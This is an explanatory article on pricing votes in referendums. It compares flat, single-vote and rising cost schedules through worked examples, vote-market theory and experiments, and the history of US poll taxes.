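# Pricing votes in a referendum: flat, single-vote, quadratic and other cost schedules

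## How a priced referendum works

A priced referendum is a yes-or-no ballot in which voters buy their votes from the organiser. The organiser publishes a price for the first vote, the second vote and so on. Each voter buys some number of votes for one side, or none, and the side with more votes wins. Priced referendums belong to mechanism design, the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce a desired result. Here the designer mainly chooses the schedule of prices. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, call this schedule a "vote pricing rule" and have voters pay a "central clearing house". Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, describe a simpler case in which the government sells votes on a new park at $1 each, in any quantity, and builds the park if people buy more votes for it than against it.

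The argument for charging for votes starts from a defect of majority rule, which ignores how strongly voters care. Posner and Weyl imagine a community in which 10,000 people value having a park at $100 each and 11,000 people value not having it at $2 each. The majority blocks the park, and the community forgoes a net gain of $978,000, because each opponent's vote cancels out the vote of a supporter who cares fifty times as much.

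Asking people how much they care does not fix this, because the answer costs them nothing. Someone who would give $10 for the park might as well say $100. In *Quadratic Voting*, a 2018 post on the blog The Big Questions, the economist Steven Landsburg concludes that people must pay real money to prove that they care. The obvious worry is that the rich will then pay more. Posner and Weyl share this worry, at least about the $1 scheme. They argue that the wealthy would have too much influence, and that even if the wealthy ended up paying more for public projects, nothing would ensure that those projects served the public. How far the worry holds depends on the cost schedule, above all on the price of a second or a hundredth vote.

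### Who sells the votes

People use "vote buying" for two different transactions. In a private sale, one voter sells a ballot to another at a price they agree between themselves. The seller gives up a say in the outcome and keeps the money, and the total number of votes stays the same. An official seller issues a new vote for every payment, on published terms, and nobody else loses a ballot. It can add the money to the public budget or, as Posner and Weyl propose for the scheme they favour, return it to all voters in equal shares.

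A briber need not have a vote. *Frugal Bribery in Voting* (2015), a theoretical study, describes the usual model, in which an outside agent has a preferred candidate, a budget, some knowledge of how the election stands, and a cost for changing each vote. That cost may be the same for every voter or differ between them, and it may be time or effort instead of cash. The briber pays people to change ballots they already hold, and no designer sets the prices.

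Democracies outlaw buying and selling votes. Posner and Weyl support the ban in ordinary elections but deny that it is a reason to reject an official sale with well-chosen prices. They would still ban private deals between voters, because a voter facing a high price for the next vote could otherwise pay a neighbour to buy a cheaper one. Companies are the established exception, since an investor can get more votes by buying more shares and can sometimes acquire the votes without the shares.

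### The buyer's rule

Four quantities describe a voter's choice. The notation mostly follows *Quadratic Payments with constrained probabilities* (Barontini, 2021), a short mathematical essay on vote pricing.

- Value, V: what the voter would gain, in money, if the preferred side won.
- Pivotality, Δp: the rise in the chance of the preferred outcome brought by one more vote.
- Price of the i-th vote, c(i): what the voter pays for one more vote after already buying i − 1.
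- Total cost, C(x): what the voter pays for x votes altogether, or c(1) + c(2) + … + c(x).

The last two are easy to mix up. If one vote costs $1 and two votes cost $4, then C(2) is $4 and c(2) is $3. V is a difference between two outcomes, so a voter who would be $15 better off after a yes and $5 worse off after a no has a V of $20. (Lalley and Weyl write the same difference as 2u.)

Suppose a voter already holds i − 1 votes, and write p(i − 1) for the chance that the preferred side wins at that point. The voter's expected gain, less the money spent so far, is p(i − 1) × V − C(i − 1). One more vote changes this to p(i) × V − C(i). Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves [p(i) − p(i − 1)] × V − c(i), and the part in brackets is Δp. The voter therefore buys the i-th vote as long as

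Δp × V ≥ c(i).

A vote is worth the value of winning multiplied by the extra chance of winning that it brings, and a rational voter will pay up to that amount. Posner and Weyl give the example of Pro, who stands to gain $1,000 from a project, and Con, who stands to lose $50. Each believes that one vote raises their chance of winning by one percentage point. A vote is then worth $10 to Pro and 50 cents to Con, so at $1 a vote Pro buys and Con doesn't. If prices never fall from one vote to the next and each vote adds the same chance of winning, a voter can consider one vote at a time and stop at the first that costs more than it is worth. With a bulk discount, stopping there could be a mistake, because buying an overpriced first vote might give access to cheaper later ones.

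The Big Questions post names two assumptions behind this reasoning. The buyer has so little influence that a fifth vote changes the odds as much as the first did, and the payments are too small to leave the buyer feeling poorer. Models of a whole electorate usually include a third assumption, that all voters treat pivotality as the same fixed number. Economists call this price-taking, by analogy with a shopper who takes the price on the shelf as given. Lalley and Weyl use it as an approximation. It fails once a single buyer holds enough votes to make the result nearly certain.

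People may not actually decide this way. Political scientists have long applied the same rule, called the "calculus of voting", to ordinary elections, where the price is the trouble of getting to the polls. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026), for instance, a citizen votes when the probability of being pivotal, multiplied by the benefit, is at least the cost, which is the buyer's rule with i = 1. In a large electorate this probability is tiny, so only people with almost no cost should vote, and a minority can win if more of its supporters are among them. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) restates this consequence, known as the paradox of voting. Real turnout is far higher than the rule implies.

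Posner and Weyl reply that a sense of duty, or an inflated idea of one's own importance, would increase everybody's purchases by roughly the same factor, so the comparison between the two sides would not change. This fails if people with more at stake misjudge their influence by a different factor from everyone else. Posner and Weyl know of no evidence that they do, but that is weaker than evidence that they do not. The reply also works only where purchases grow in proportion to value. Under one flat price, an inflated Δp can turn a voter who would have bought nothing into one who sees no reason to stop buying.

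### The hundred-voter referendum

In a small example for comparing the schedules, a hundred people vote on a proposal. Sixty oppose it, and each would gain $10 from its defeat. Forty support it, and each would gain $20 from its passing. Each vote bought changes the proposal's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, so Δp is 0.001 for everybody.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of voters | 60 | 40 |
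| Value to each, V | $10 | $20 |
| Total value | $600 | $800 |
| Worth of one more vote, Δp × V | 1 cent | 2 cents |

The proposal loses a head count by 60 to 40. Measured by total value, it ought to pass, because supporters would gain $200 more than opponents would lose. If each supporter paid $15 into a fund, the resulting $600 would cover every opponent's $10 loss, and each supporter would still be $5 ahead.

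The bottom row is the one that matters for pricing, since it shows the most that each kind of voter will pay for another vote. The 2 cents is an average over the possible outcomes. As Barontini points out, a referendum happens once and its outcome is all or nothing, so a supporter ends up with either the full $20 of value or none of it. The amounts are small only because the stakes are small. Posner and Weyl use the same pivotality in an illustration based on Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. In their example, a vote is worth $6 to a supporter of the ban who would pay $6,000 to pass it, and $20 to an opponent who would pay $20,000 to stop it.

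The organiser sees only a list of purchases, not the table, so the schedule has to produce a sound decision from those purchases alone. The example also doesn't explain why supporters have the higher value. The proposal may matter twice as much to them, or they may be richer and miss $20 less than an opponent misses $10.

### Wealth, value or neither

Designers disagree about what a voter's influence should depend on. Those who want the side with the larger total value to win will want influence to be proportional to value, so that a supporter in the example has twice the influence of an opponent. Lalley and Weyl argue for this by describing one person, one vote as a form of rationing. Everyone receives one unit of influence on every decision, and nobody can give up a say on an issue they don't care about to gain a larger say on one they do.

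Another designer may not want influence to depend on money or strength of feeling. Posner and Weyl, who would replace majority rule, grant that it treats people fairly by giving everyone an equal chance to affect the result. Under majority rule, the organiser also does not need to find out how much anybody cares. And wanting an outcome strongly is not in itself a good reason to get it, as people who distrust special interests would argue.

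Some people also defend giving wealthier voters more influence. In a company, one vote per share ties each shareholder's power to the money they have at risk. Landsburg offered a more general defence when a reader of The Big Questions asked about Jeff Bezos. He answered that a very rich man will get more of something than other people do, and that anyone who objects should talk about redistributing income rather than changing the voting scheme. He added that the proceeds of the vote sale could go to the less wealthy anyway. This defence will persuade only people who accept willingness to pay, the money a voter would give up for an outcome, as the measure of how much the outcome matters. Willingness to pay usually rises with wealth, so a $20 bid from a rich voter may reflect a weaker concern than a $10 bid from a poor one. Posner and Weyl concede this for goods such as parks or marriage rights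 but deny it for cash transfers, since a rich person will not pay more than a dollar to receive a dollar.

This way of comparing pricing rules owes much to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His primer *Quadratic payments* (Buterin, 2019) begins with a donor instead of a voter. In its example, an author will write an article if donations reach $1,000. Each dollar raises the chance of that by p, and a reader who values the article at V keeps giving as long as p × V is more than 1. Buterin then compares three rules: "one dollar one vote"; one person one vote, under which a second contribution in effect costs infinity; and a quadratic rule, under which each contribution costs more than the last by the same amount. Buterin judges that the first rule favours people who care a great deal or are wealthy, and that the second favours people who care only a little.

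In Barontini's formulas, a flat price is c(i) = c for every vote i, and the single-vote rule is c(1) = c, with an infinite price for every later vote. Barontini half-jokingly called the flat price "too plutocratic" and the single-vote rule "too democratic". Influence follows wealth under a plutocratic rule and is equal for every person under a democratic one.

Both words had a longer history in writing about votes and money. The law review article *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* describes how historians of nineteenth-century companies contrast "democratic" charters, which gave each shareholder one vote or capped the votes of large holders, with the "plutocratic" rule of one vote per share. Closer to Barontini's source, Buterin's *Governance, Part 2* (2019) had attacked blockchains that let people vote in proportion to the coins they hold, under the subtitle "Plutocracy Is Still Bad",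 but Barontini cites neither work.

### Two meanings of "linear"

The word "linear" often causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Barontini calls c(i) = c × i a "linear" cost function because the price of each successive vote rises in a straight line, from 1 cent to 2 cents to 3. The total bill for one, two and three votes is then 1, 3 and 6 cents, which grows roughly with the square of the number bought. When Lalley and Weyl write of "linear voting", and Buterin of "linear vote-buying", they mean that the total bill rises in a straight line, from 1 cent to 2 cents to 3, so every vote costs the same 1 cent. These writers recommend the first schedule and warn against the second. Lalley and Weyl also use Barontini's meaning in their abstract, where they praise the quadratic rule for having "marginal costs linear in votes purchased". "Flat" is a safer word for a schedule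 on which c(i) is the same for every i.

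## A flat price for every vote

When every vote costs the same price, c, the buyer's rule is to take one more vote as long as Δp × V is at least c. If pivotality is a fixed number, nothing in this comparison changes as the voter goes on buying. Barontini rearranges it into a threshold on value:

V ≥ c/Δp.

A voter whose V is below c/Δp buys no votes, because even the first costs more than it is worth to them. Above that threshold, every vote is worth more than its price, so the voter keeps buying until the money runs out. A voter with a budget of B dollars therefore buys B/c votes, and among those who buy, the number of votes depends on their budget and not on how much they care about the outcome.

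In the hundred-voter referendum Δp is 0.001, so a price of 1.5 cents puts the threshold at $15. Supporters, at $20, are above it and opponents, at $10, are below. A price of 0.5 cents lowers the threshold to $5, which is below both groups' values, so everybody spends all they have. Suppose each opponent has $3 to spend and each supporter has 50 cents. At 0.5 cents, an opponent buys 600 votes and a supporter buys 100. In the last row of the table, the two groups' budgets are swapped.

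| Price per vote | Budget per opponent | Budget per supporter | Votes against | Votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cents | $3 | 50 cents | 0 | 1,320 | Passes |
| 0.5 cents | $3 | 50 cents | 36,000 | 4,000 | Fails |
| 0.5 cents | 50 cents | $3 | 6,000 | 24,000 | Passes |

Each voter's value is the same in the last two rows, so the proposal fails in one and passes in the other only because different people hold the money. Equal budgets wouldn't fix the scheme either. If everyone had $1, each voter would buy 200 votes and the opponents would win by 12,000 to 8,000, the same 60-to-40 split as the head count that the sale was supposed to improve on.

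The sale at 1.5 cents gives the right answer, but only because the organiser picked a price between 1 and 2 cents, which requires knowing both groups' values and the pivotality. Even at such a price, the sale does not compare the two sides' total values. If a single supporter faced 99 opponents, only the supporter would buy at 1.5 cents, and the proposal would pass, for a gain of $20 and a loss of $990.

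One practical merit of a flat price is that nobody saves money by spreading purchases over several false names. Flat pricing is also the rule closest to how shareholders and crypto token holders already vote.

### Wealth or intensity

Critics of the flat price disagree about what is wrong with it. Barontini, following Buterin, concludes that it gives wealthy people a lot of influence regardless of how much they care. Lalley and Weyl conclude that it leads to "dictatorship of the most intense voter". These look like rival predictions, since the richest voter and the most intense voter may be different people and may even be on opposite sides.

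The disagreement comes from the budgets, specifically from whether voters run out of money before pivotality falls. Barontini's voters buy as many votes as they can afford, and pivotality never changes. Lalley and Weyl give every voter a large stock of credits, so nobody runs out. They find that as a rising schedule gets flatter and flatter, a voter with a slightly higher value ends up buying infinitely more votes.

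Pivotality must eventually fall. If every vote changed the proposal's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, a thousand votes would take it from 0 to 100%, and a single opponent buys 600 in the second row of the table. A constant Δp is plausible only while purchases stay small. If each voter had just one cent to spend, they would together buy 120 votes against and 80 for at the 0.5-cent price. The margin of 40 votes would shift the chance of passing by four percentage points, so treating Δp as constant would cause little error. In that range, budgets are decisive, as Barontini argues.

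When people have more money, they keep buying votes until another vote is worth no more than its price, which happens when Δp × V = c. Votes for the same side are interchangeable, so everyone on that side faces the same Δp as well as the same c, and the equation can hold for only one value of V. That must be the highest V on that side, because anyone with a higher one would keep buying, which would lower Δp. For everyone else on that side, Δp × V is less than c, so they leave the buying to those with the highest V.

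Suppose the proposal's chance of passing equals its share of all the votes bought. At half a cent a vote, purchases in the hundred-voter referendum settle at about 889 votes for and 444 against, which gives the proposal a two-in-three chance. Another vote in favour would then raise that chance by 0.00025, which is worth half a cent to somebody with a V of $20. Another vote against would lower it by 0.0005, which is worth half a cent to somebody with a V of $10. The 40 supporters spend $4.44 between them and the 60 opponents spend $2.22, and these totals would be the same if each group had only one member.

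Suppose one supporter instead has a V of $30. This person buys all the votes in favour, about 1,125, and the proposal's chance rises to three in four. A further vote is worth only a third of a cent to the other supporters, so they buy nothing. "Dictator" is a strong word for this buyer, who still faces a rival on the other side and loses a quarter of the time, but the other 98 of the hundred voters could stay at home without changing the proposal's chance.

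A limited budget can still change who buys the votes. If the $30 supporter has only 50 cents, that person can buy only 100 votes, and the $20 supporters buy the other 789. So supporters with lower values buy the votes that those with higher values can't afford. Since V usually rises with wealth, a rich voter has two advantages under a flat price, a larger budget and probably a higher V.

*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) shows the same switch between value and budget in a model of outside vote buyers. Two parties take turns raising the price they offer for ballots. Each knows what winning is worth to the other, and each must pay for the ballots it collects even if it loses. The party that values winning more wins and pays almost nothing. In the paper's three-voter example, winning is worth 4.2 to one party and 2.2 to the other, and the smallest unit of money is 1. The first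 party offers 1 per vote. The second never bids, because it would lose any bidding war and still have to pay for a vote. When each party's budget is capped at no more than winning is worth to it, the party with the larger budget wins instead, again paying almost nothing.

Voters' preferences make no difference in either version, because a single ballot is so unlikely to be decisive that its owner sells to whoever offers more, even a side the voter opposes. Dekel and colleagues cite historical work by Anderson and Tollison, who claim that bribes were small in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot. That fits the model, though prices would also be low if few voters cared who won.

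### When voters sell to each other

In a private market, unlike an official sale, the supply of votes is fixed. Many economists expected such a market to improve on majority rule because people who care a great deal would buy votes from people who hardly care. The money would compensate the sellers for losing their say, and the decision would go to the side with more at stake. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) traces the idea to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock in 1962 and to a series of papers over the following decade.

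An early objection was that a trade between two voters can hurt a third, because it changes the outcome for everybody. In 1973 Riker and Brams published examples of vote swaps across several issues in which each swap benefits the pair who make it, but together the swaps leave some members of the group worse off and none better off. McKelvey and Ordeshook later observed such cases in the laboratory. Buchanan and Tullock had themselves noted that requiring everyone's consent avoids the problem, because every voter is then pivotal and a buyer has to compensate them all. Under majority rule a buyer needs to pay only half the voters or fewer.

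A more basic difficulty is that an ordinary market for votes may have no equilibrium price. Casella and colleagues explain this with an example of three voters. Maud and Mary prefer option M, which is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary. Eve prefers option E, which is worth 30 to her. Majority rule selects M, although its total value is 22 and E's is 30. All three would gain if Eve bought the other two votes for 13 each. She would be 4 better off than if she had lost, and Maud and Mary would each receive more than M was worth to them.

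A market wouldn't produce that deal, because Eve needs only one extra vote. Suppose she buys Maud's for 11. Mary's vote then can't affect the result, so she would sell it for less than 11, but nobody wants it. The same happens at any other positive price at which Eve buys one vote. At a price of zero, Eve wants a vote but there are not enough willing sellers. A price at which nobody trades can't last either, because Maud and Mary both want to sell at 30 or more, and Eve wants to buy at anything lower. So no price makes the number of votes on offer equal to the number that people want.

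Hiding the voters' preferences from each other does not solve this. Suppose each of the three thinks the other two are equally likely to favour either option. With one vote each, everyone has a three-in-four chance of getting their way. Buying a second vote raises a voter's chance to certainty, and selling their only vote lowers it to one half. Gaining or losing a vote therefore matters by a quarter of the voter's value, which is 7.5 for Eve and 2.5 for Maud. Eve wants to buy at any price below 7.5, and Maud wants to sell at any price above 2.5.

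### A market that balances on average

Casella and colleagues address the missing price by using a weaker definition of equilibrium. In their "ex ante competitive equilibrium", voters may choose at random between buying and selling, and supply has to equal demand only on average. When there are too many buyers or sellers, a rationing rule takes the orders in random sequence and fills each one completely or not at all.

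When the three voters' preferences are hidden, the price is 3. Maud offers her vote, Eve asks for one, and Mary tosses a coin to decide whether to offer or ask. On average, the three together ask for one and a half votes and offer the same number.

Mary is willing to toss a coin because trying to buy and trying to sell are each worth 7.5 to her. If she tries to buy, she competes with Eve for Maud's vote. Half the time she gets it, controls the result, and is left with 12 − 3 = 9. Otherwise Eve controls the result and agrees with Mary half the time, which is worth 6 to Mary. If Mary tries to sell, Eve is certain to control the result, which is again worth 6 to Mary, and Mary has an even chance of collecting the 3.

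The price follows the same logic in larger groups. Take an odd number of voters, n, and write V₂ for the second-highest value among them. Anyone who wants control has to buy (n − 1)/2 votes to add to their own. For the second-keenest voter, buying them at a flat market price c brings V₂ for certain, less c × (n − 1)/2. Selling brings c, plus an even chance that the person in control wants the same outcome, worth V₂/2. The two are equal when

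c = V₂/(n + 1).

For Mary this is 12/4 = 3. The formula holds if the highest value exceeds the second-highest by a small margin, which never needs to be more than 3 per cent. If the two are closer, the price is more complicated. The votes needed for control cost a quarter of V₂ in a group of three and a third in a group of five. As the group grows, the cost approaches half of V₂ but never reaches it, because the price of each vote falls as the number needed rises.

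Everybody except the two keenest voters offers to sell. Each of those two either asks for exactly enough votes to control the result or offers to sell too. Buying fewer votes would be a waste, because a minority of the votes is worthless once someone else holds the majority, and buying more would also be a waste. So whenever votes are traded, one person ends up with a majority and decides alone. In a group of n voters, the chance that no trade takes place is at most 1/(n + 1)², or 1 per cent in a group of nine.

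This dictator is one of the two people who care most, so in a small group the result can be better than under majority rule. But the equilibrium for Maud, Mary and Eve stays the same if E is worth only 15 to Eve, and then her control does more harm than good. In large groups the harm outweighs the benefit. The model assumes that every voter is equally likely to be on either side, regardless of how much the outcome is worth to them. Under majority rule with 501 voters, each then has about a 51.8 per cent chance of getting their way, because there is a small chance that their own ballot breaks a tie. Under a dictator, 500 of them have a 50 per cent chance, and the dictator is certain to get their way. The 500 lose 1.8 percentage points each, or about 900 in all, and the dictator gains 48.

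The dictator's value therefore has to be very large to make up the difference. Casella and colleagues calculate that with 501 voters, the highest value must be at least about 20 times the average of everyone below the top two. The required multiple grows with the number of voters, n, because a voter's chance of breaking a tie shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the chance of becoming the dictator shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the market does worse than majority rule in a group of any size.

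### The Caltech experiment

In June 2009 Casella and colleagues tested the theory on students at Caltech. They ran four sessions with five students and four with nine, each lasting 20 rounds. In every round, each student started with one vote and learned privately which of two outcomes would earn them points, and how many. The students then had two minutes to post and accept offers for votes on their screens before the group decided by majority. Each student's point value stayed the same for five rounds, but the computer randomly reassigned which outcome would earn them those points every round.

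The researchers used four sets of values for each group size. The two highest values were 957 and 903 in two of the sets, and 753 and 501 in the other two. Within each pair, the remaining values were bunched near the bottom in one set, so that the keenest voters stood out, and near the top in the other. The price formula uses only the second-highest value, so the predicted price is the same for both sets in a pair.

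Prices began too high and fell as the students gained experience. Some excess is to be expected, because cautious people will pay extra to avoid leaving the decision to someone else. An extremely cautious voter treats selling a vote as certain defeat, which doubles the equilibrium price. The theory therefore gives a range of prices instead of a single figure.

| Group size | Two highest values | Predicted price range | Estimated long-run price, others low | Estimated long-run price, others high |
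|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 957 and 903 | 151–302 | 233 | 242 |
| Five | 753 and 501 | 84–168 | 117 | 162 |
| Nine | 957 and 903 | 90–180 | 196 | 200 |
| Nine | 753 and 501 | 50–100 | 136 | 143 |

Allowing for statistical error, six of the eight estimates are compatible with the predicted range, and the two in the bottom row are slightly too high. In three of the four rows the two estimates are close together, as the formula predicts. In the remaining row, for five people with top values of 753 and 501, the estimates are 45 points apart, but the margins of error are wide, so that gap may be due to chance. The differences between large and small groups are not statistically significant either.

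Dictators were less common than the theory predicts. In the five-person groups, one of the two keenest voters ended up with a majority of the votes in 62.5 per cent of rounds, and in 80 per cent of rounds in the last quarter of each session. In the nine-person groups, the figures were only 10 and 20 per cent. A voter needs four extra votes to control a nine-person group, and the students nearly always traded votes one at a time, so two minutes may have been too short. Casella and colleagues suspect that these markets had not yet settled. The nine-person results are therefore weak support for the theory, whose most striking claims are about groups of hundreds.

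To judge efficiency, the researchers took the final distribution of votes in each round, averaged the total payoff over every possible way of splitting the students between the two sides, and compared the result with the payoff from a plain majority vote. The market did significantly better for only one of the eight combinations of values and group size, the nine-person group with top values of 753 and 501 and the rest low. It did significantly worse in all four cases where the other values were bunched near the top. In half of the cases the students earned more than the theory predicted, largely because fewer dictators emerged than expected, which brought the market closer to majority rule.

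### When everyone knows who is in the minority

In most real votes, people know which side is larger. *Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) extends the model to that case. The keenest member of each side now competes for control, and everybody else offers to sell. The majority's buyer has to enter the market mainly to stop allies from selling to the other side. Casella and Turban compare the contest to an all-pay auction, in which losing bidders also have to pay and only the two people with the most to gain compete.

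The price and the buyers' strategies do not depend on the size of the minority. In a large electorate, the two keenest voters almost always each ask for a majority of the votes. Only one order can be filled, and the rationing rule picks it at random. The minority therefore wins half the time, whether it is 10 or 40 per cent of the electorate.

If the hundred-voter referendum had one more opponent, so that there could be no tie, a vote would cost 19.6 cents under Casella and Turban's formulas. A controlling package of 50 votes would cost $9.80, and the supporters would win 51 per cent of the time. This is better for them than a majority vote, which they always lose although they have more at stake. But the chance of winning would also be 51 per cent for a single supporter with $20 at stake against a hundred opponents with $1,000 at stake between them.

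On average the second kind of mistake loses more value, at least in the case that Casella and Turban analyse, where both sides draw their values from the same distribution. In a big electorate the larger group then nearly always has the larger total, so a coin toss picks the side with the smaller total about half the time. Compared with a majority vote, it loses 25 per cent of the value when the minority is a third of the electorate, and more than 40 per cent when it is 15 per cent. Casella and Turban accept that a market could beat majority rule if minority voters typically cared much more, as the supporters in the example do.

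The prediction that any minority wins half the time also depends on the market filling orders completely or not at all. If the market could fill orders in part, a buyer might have to pay for a useless package one vote short of control. The same kind of equilibrium can still exist in small groups under partial filling, but the chance that it does falls towards zero as the electorate grows.

### Putting party leaders in charge

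Long before this work, most theorists had abandoned the subject because of the missing equilibrium. In 1974 the political scientist John Ferejohn wrote that "we really know very little theoretically about vote trading". Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, quote him and report that later writers repeated this view, after which interest in voters trading among themselves nearly ended.

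Researchers who continued to study vote markets put somebody in charge of the trading. In *Equilibrium and Efficiency in an Organized Vote Market*, Philipson and Snyder (1996) have a "specialist" direct the trades. Their market always reaches an equilibrium, and whenever anyone buys votes, the new outcome is better for some people and worse for nobody. Koford's 1982 model had also supported organised trading. Casella and colleagues object that these results depend heavily on the assumptions. Philipson and Snyder allow only trades that every member of both parties prefers to no trade, so their market can hardly make anyone worse off. Koford has the two party leaders cooperate to maximise their members' total gain.

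Casella and colleagues drop those assumptions and treat trade between party leaders as a bargain between a seller and a buyer. Without a deal the majority wins, so its leader in effect owns the decision, and the minority's leader can offer to buy it. Neither knows how much the other side cares. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee every worthwhile deal, unless an outsider subsidises it or someone has to take part against their will. The buyer bids low to get a better price, so some worthwhile deals fail. If both leaders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the same maximum, the buyer's best offer is half of what winning is worth to the minority. The deal then goes through only if the minority's value is at least twice the majority's.

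The open market fails in the opposite direction. The predictions below are for a majority of three voters and a minority of two.

| | Party leaders | Open market |
|---|---|---|
| How often the minority ought to win | 50% | 22.5% |
| How often it wins | 25% | 52.5% |
| Share of the best possible total value, with trade | 94% | 84.2% |
| The same share under a majority vote without trade | 75% | 95% |

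The two columns have different baselines because each side's value in the open market was the sum of its members' values, while each leader received a single random value. The minority leader therefore had an even chance of having the higher value. Because the baselines differ, the results are best compared within each column. Trade between leaders does better than a majority vote, and trade in the open market does worse.

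Casella and colleagues tested both arrangements in sessions of 25 rounds at New York University and Caltech. In all four sessions with leaders of unequal parties, the minority won less often than it should have, but total earnings were higher than a majority vote would have produced. In all six sessions of the open market, the minority won too often and earnings were lower. Another six sessions had leaders of equal parties. Bargaining between them can in theory be fully efficient because neither side starts with control of the decision. Earnings in those sessions were also higher than a vote without trade would have produced, but they fell short of full efficiency, partly because the less keen leader sometimes bought out the keener one.

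The experiment leaves out the hardest part of a leader's job, which is finding out how much the members care about winning. Each "party" was one student, whose screen showed exactly what winning was worth. The theory likewise assumes that leaders know their members' total value and can settle any compensation within the group. A real leader would have to ask the members, who would have the same reasons to exaggerate as anyone else who doesn't have to pay for their answer.

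## One vote per person, free or for a fee

The single-vote rule sets c(1) = c and makes every later vote infinitely expensive, so a voter buys one vote if Δp × V is at least c and otherwise buys none. When c is zero, this is an ordinary referendum. In the hundred-voter example, everybody then votes and the proposal fails by 60 to 40. A supporter with $20 at stake counts for as much as an opponent with $10, and a rich voter for as much as a poor one, so influence depends on neither value nor wealth. A rising schedule approaches the same result as it gets steeper. Barontini calls the single-vote rule "too democratic", but that description fits only if the fee is low enough for everybody to pay.

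In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must produce a win or a tie for every possible set of ballots. It must treat all voters alike, so swapping two people's ballots doesn't change the result. It must treat both options alike, so reversing every ballot reverses the result. And if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option must win outright.

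The proof begins with the condition that all voters count alike, so only the number of ballots on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, reversing every ballot must reverse the result but leaves the count unchanged, so the result must be a tie. By the last condition, one more vote then wins, and further votes for the same side can't undo the win. May's ballots record only support, opposition or indifference. His theorem is therefore a strong argument for majority rule among rules that ignore strength of feeling, but it doesn't show that a rule should ignore strength of feeling.

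### What a fee changes

A fee applies the flat-price threshold, c/Δp, to the first vote only. In the hundred-voter referendum it gives these results:

| Fee | Opponents voting | Supporters voting | Fees collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 60 | 40 | 0 | Fails |
| 0.5 cents | 60 | 40 | 50 cents | Fails |
| 1.5 cents | 0 | 40 | 60 cents | Passes |
| 3 cents | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody votes |

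As with a flat price, the organiser has to know that the right fee lies between 1 and 2 cents. But an opponent with $3 to spend, who could buy 600 votes at a flat 0.5 cents, can now buy only one. A voter's wealth matters only if it affects V or leaves them unable to afford the fee.

The organiser counts everyone who pays the fee equally, however much they stand to gain. Suppose thirty of the sixty opponents would gain $1,000 each from the proposal's defeat instead of $10. At a fee of 1.5 cents, those thirty vote and the other thirty stay at home. The proposal, which would have failed in a free vote, passes by 40 to 30, even though its defeat is worth $30,300 to the opponents and its passing is worth $800 to the supporters.

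A fee can still improve on a free vote if many people hardly care. *The Benefits of Costly Voting* (Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles, 2010) argues this with two voters on opposite sides. To put it in dollars, suppose each voter's V is equally likely to be $10 or $50. If voting is free, both vote and a coin toss settles the tie. A vote always raises the voter's chance of winning by a half, so it is worth $5 to a mild voter and $25 to a keen one, and a fee just above $5 keeps mild voters at home. Half the time, one voter is mild and the other keen. The keen one then wins for certain, which is worth $20 more to the two voters combined than a coin toss, or $10 on average over all cases. Together they pay about $5 in fees on average, so they gain overall even if the fees are wasted.

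If a keen voter's V is only $30, the average gain is $5 and the fees cancel it. Chakravarty and colleagues' illustration has this three-to-one ratio and shows a net gain, but only because they credit a voter with half of what a vote is worth. Their general conclusion that a fee helps when there are many mild voters to keep out and the average value is high doesn't depend on that error. They suggest that a government may want a poll tax in such cases.

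### One fee in a large electorate

So far Δp has been a fixed 0.001. In practice it depends on how many people vote. If n people vote and the two sides are evenly matched, one more vote changes the chance of winning by roughly 0.4/√n. Somebody with value V pays the fee only if 0.4 × V/√n is at least c. Turnout therefore cannot rise above

n = (0.4 × V/c)²,

where V is the highest value in the electorate. With a highest value of $1,000 and a fee of $1.50, the ceiling is about 71,000 voters, in a country of one million or of a hundred million. The bigger country has more people with values near the top, and they fill the 71,000 places. Everyone else finds that a vote is worth less than $1.50.

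According to Eguia and Xefteris, in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, if taking part has the same fixed cost for everyone in a large society, only the people with the greatest willingness to pay take part, and they are both very rich and very concerned about the outcome. On one standard assumption about how the value of a dollar falls with wealth, a household with an income of $142,000 will pay about five times as much as one with $28,000 for an outcome that matters equally to both. The poorer household would have to care about five times as strongly to be willing to pay the same price. Charging everyone the same price for one vote therefore selects voters partly by wealth.

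The small number of voters is itself a problem. The economists Krishna and Morgan studied elections in which one candidate is the correct choice and voters have only partial information. If voting has the same fixed cost for everyone, the expected number of voters stays finite however large the electorate becomes, and the wrong candidate sometimes wins. If the cost differs from person to person, the number of voters grows without limit as the electorate grows, and the correct candidate wins.

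### Poll taxes

Some US states charged a fee of this kind for decades. By the early 1900s, all eleven former Confederate states required voters to pay a poll tax, mainly to keep Black citizens from voting, though it also kept out many poor white citizens. The tax was usually $1 to $2 a year. In some states unpaid taxes accumulated, and until 1953 an Alabamian who had never paid could owe up to $36.

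When the Twenty-fourth Amendment banned poll taxes in federal elections in 1964, five states still had them. Virginia went on charging $1.50 a year for state elections, and could require a voter to pay three years' tax at least six months before polling day. In *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966) the Supreme Court struck down the tax by six votes to three. Justice Douglas wrote for the majority that wealth has nothing to do with a person's qualification to vote, and that any fee for voting breaches the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The dissenting justices thought a state could reasonably believe that people who pay a poll tax take more interest in its affairs.

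The screening argument for a fee is that people who pay to vote care more about the outcome. In theory, a fee does select people with a higher willingness to pay, but it cannot separate those who care more from those who can more easily afford $1.50. The people the poll tax excluded were also much poorer than the rest of the population, and willingness to pay is least reliable as a guide to concern when wealth differs that much.

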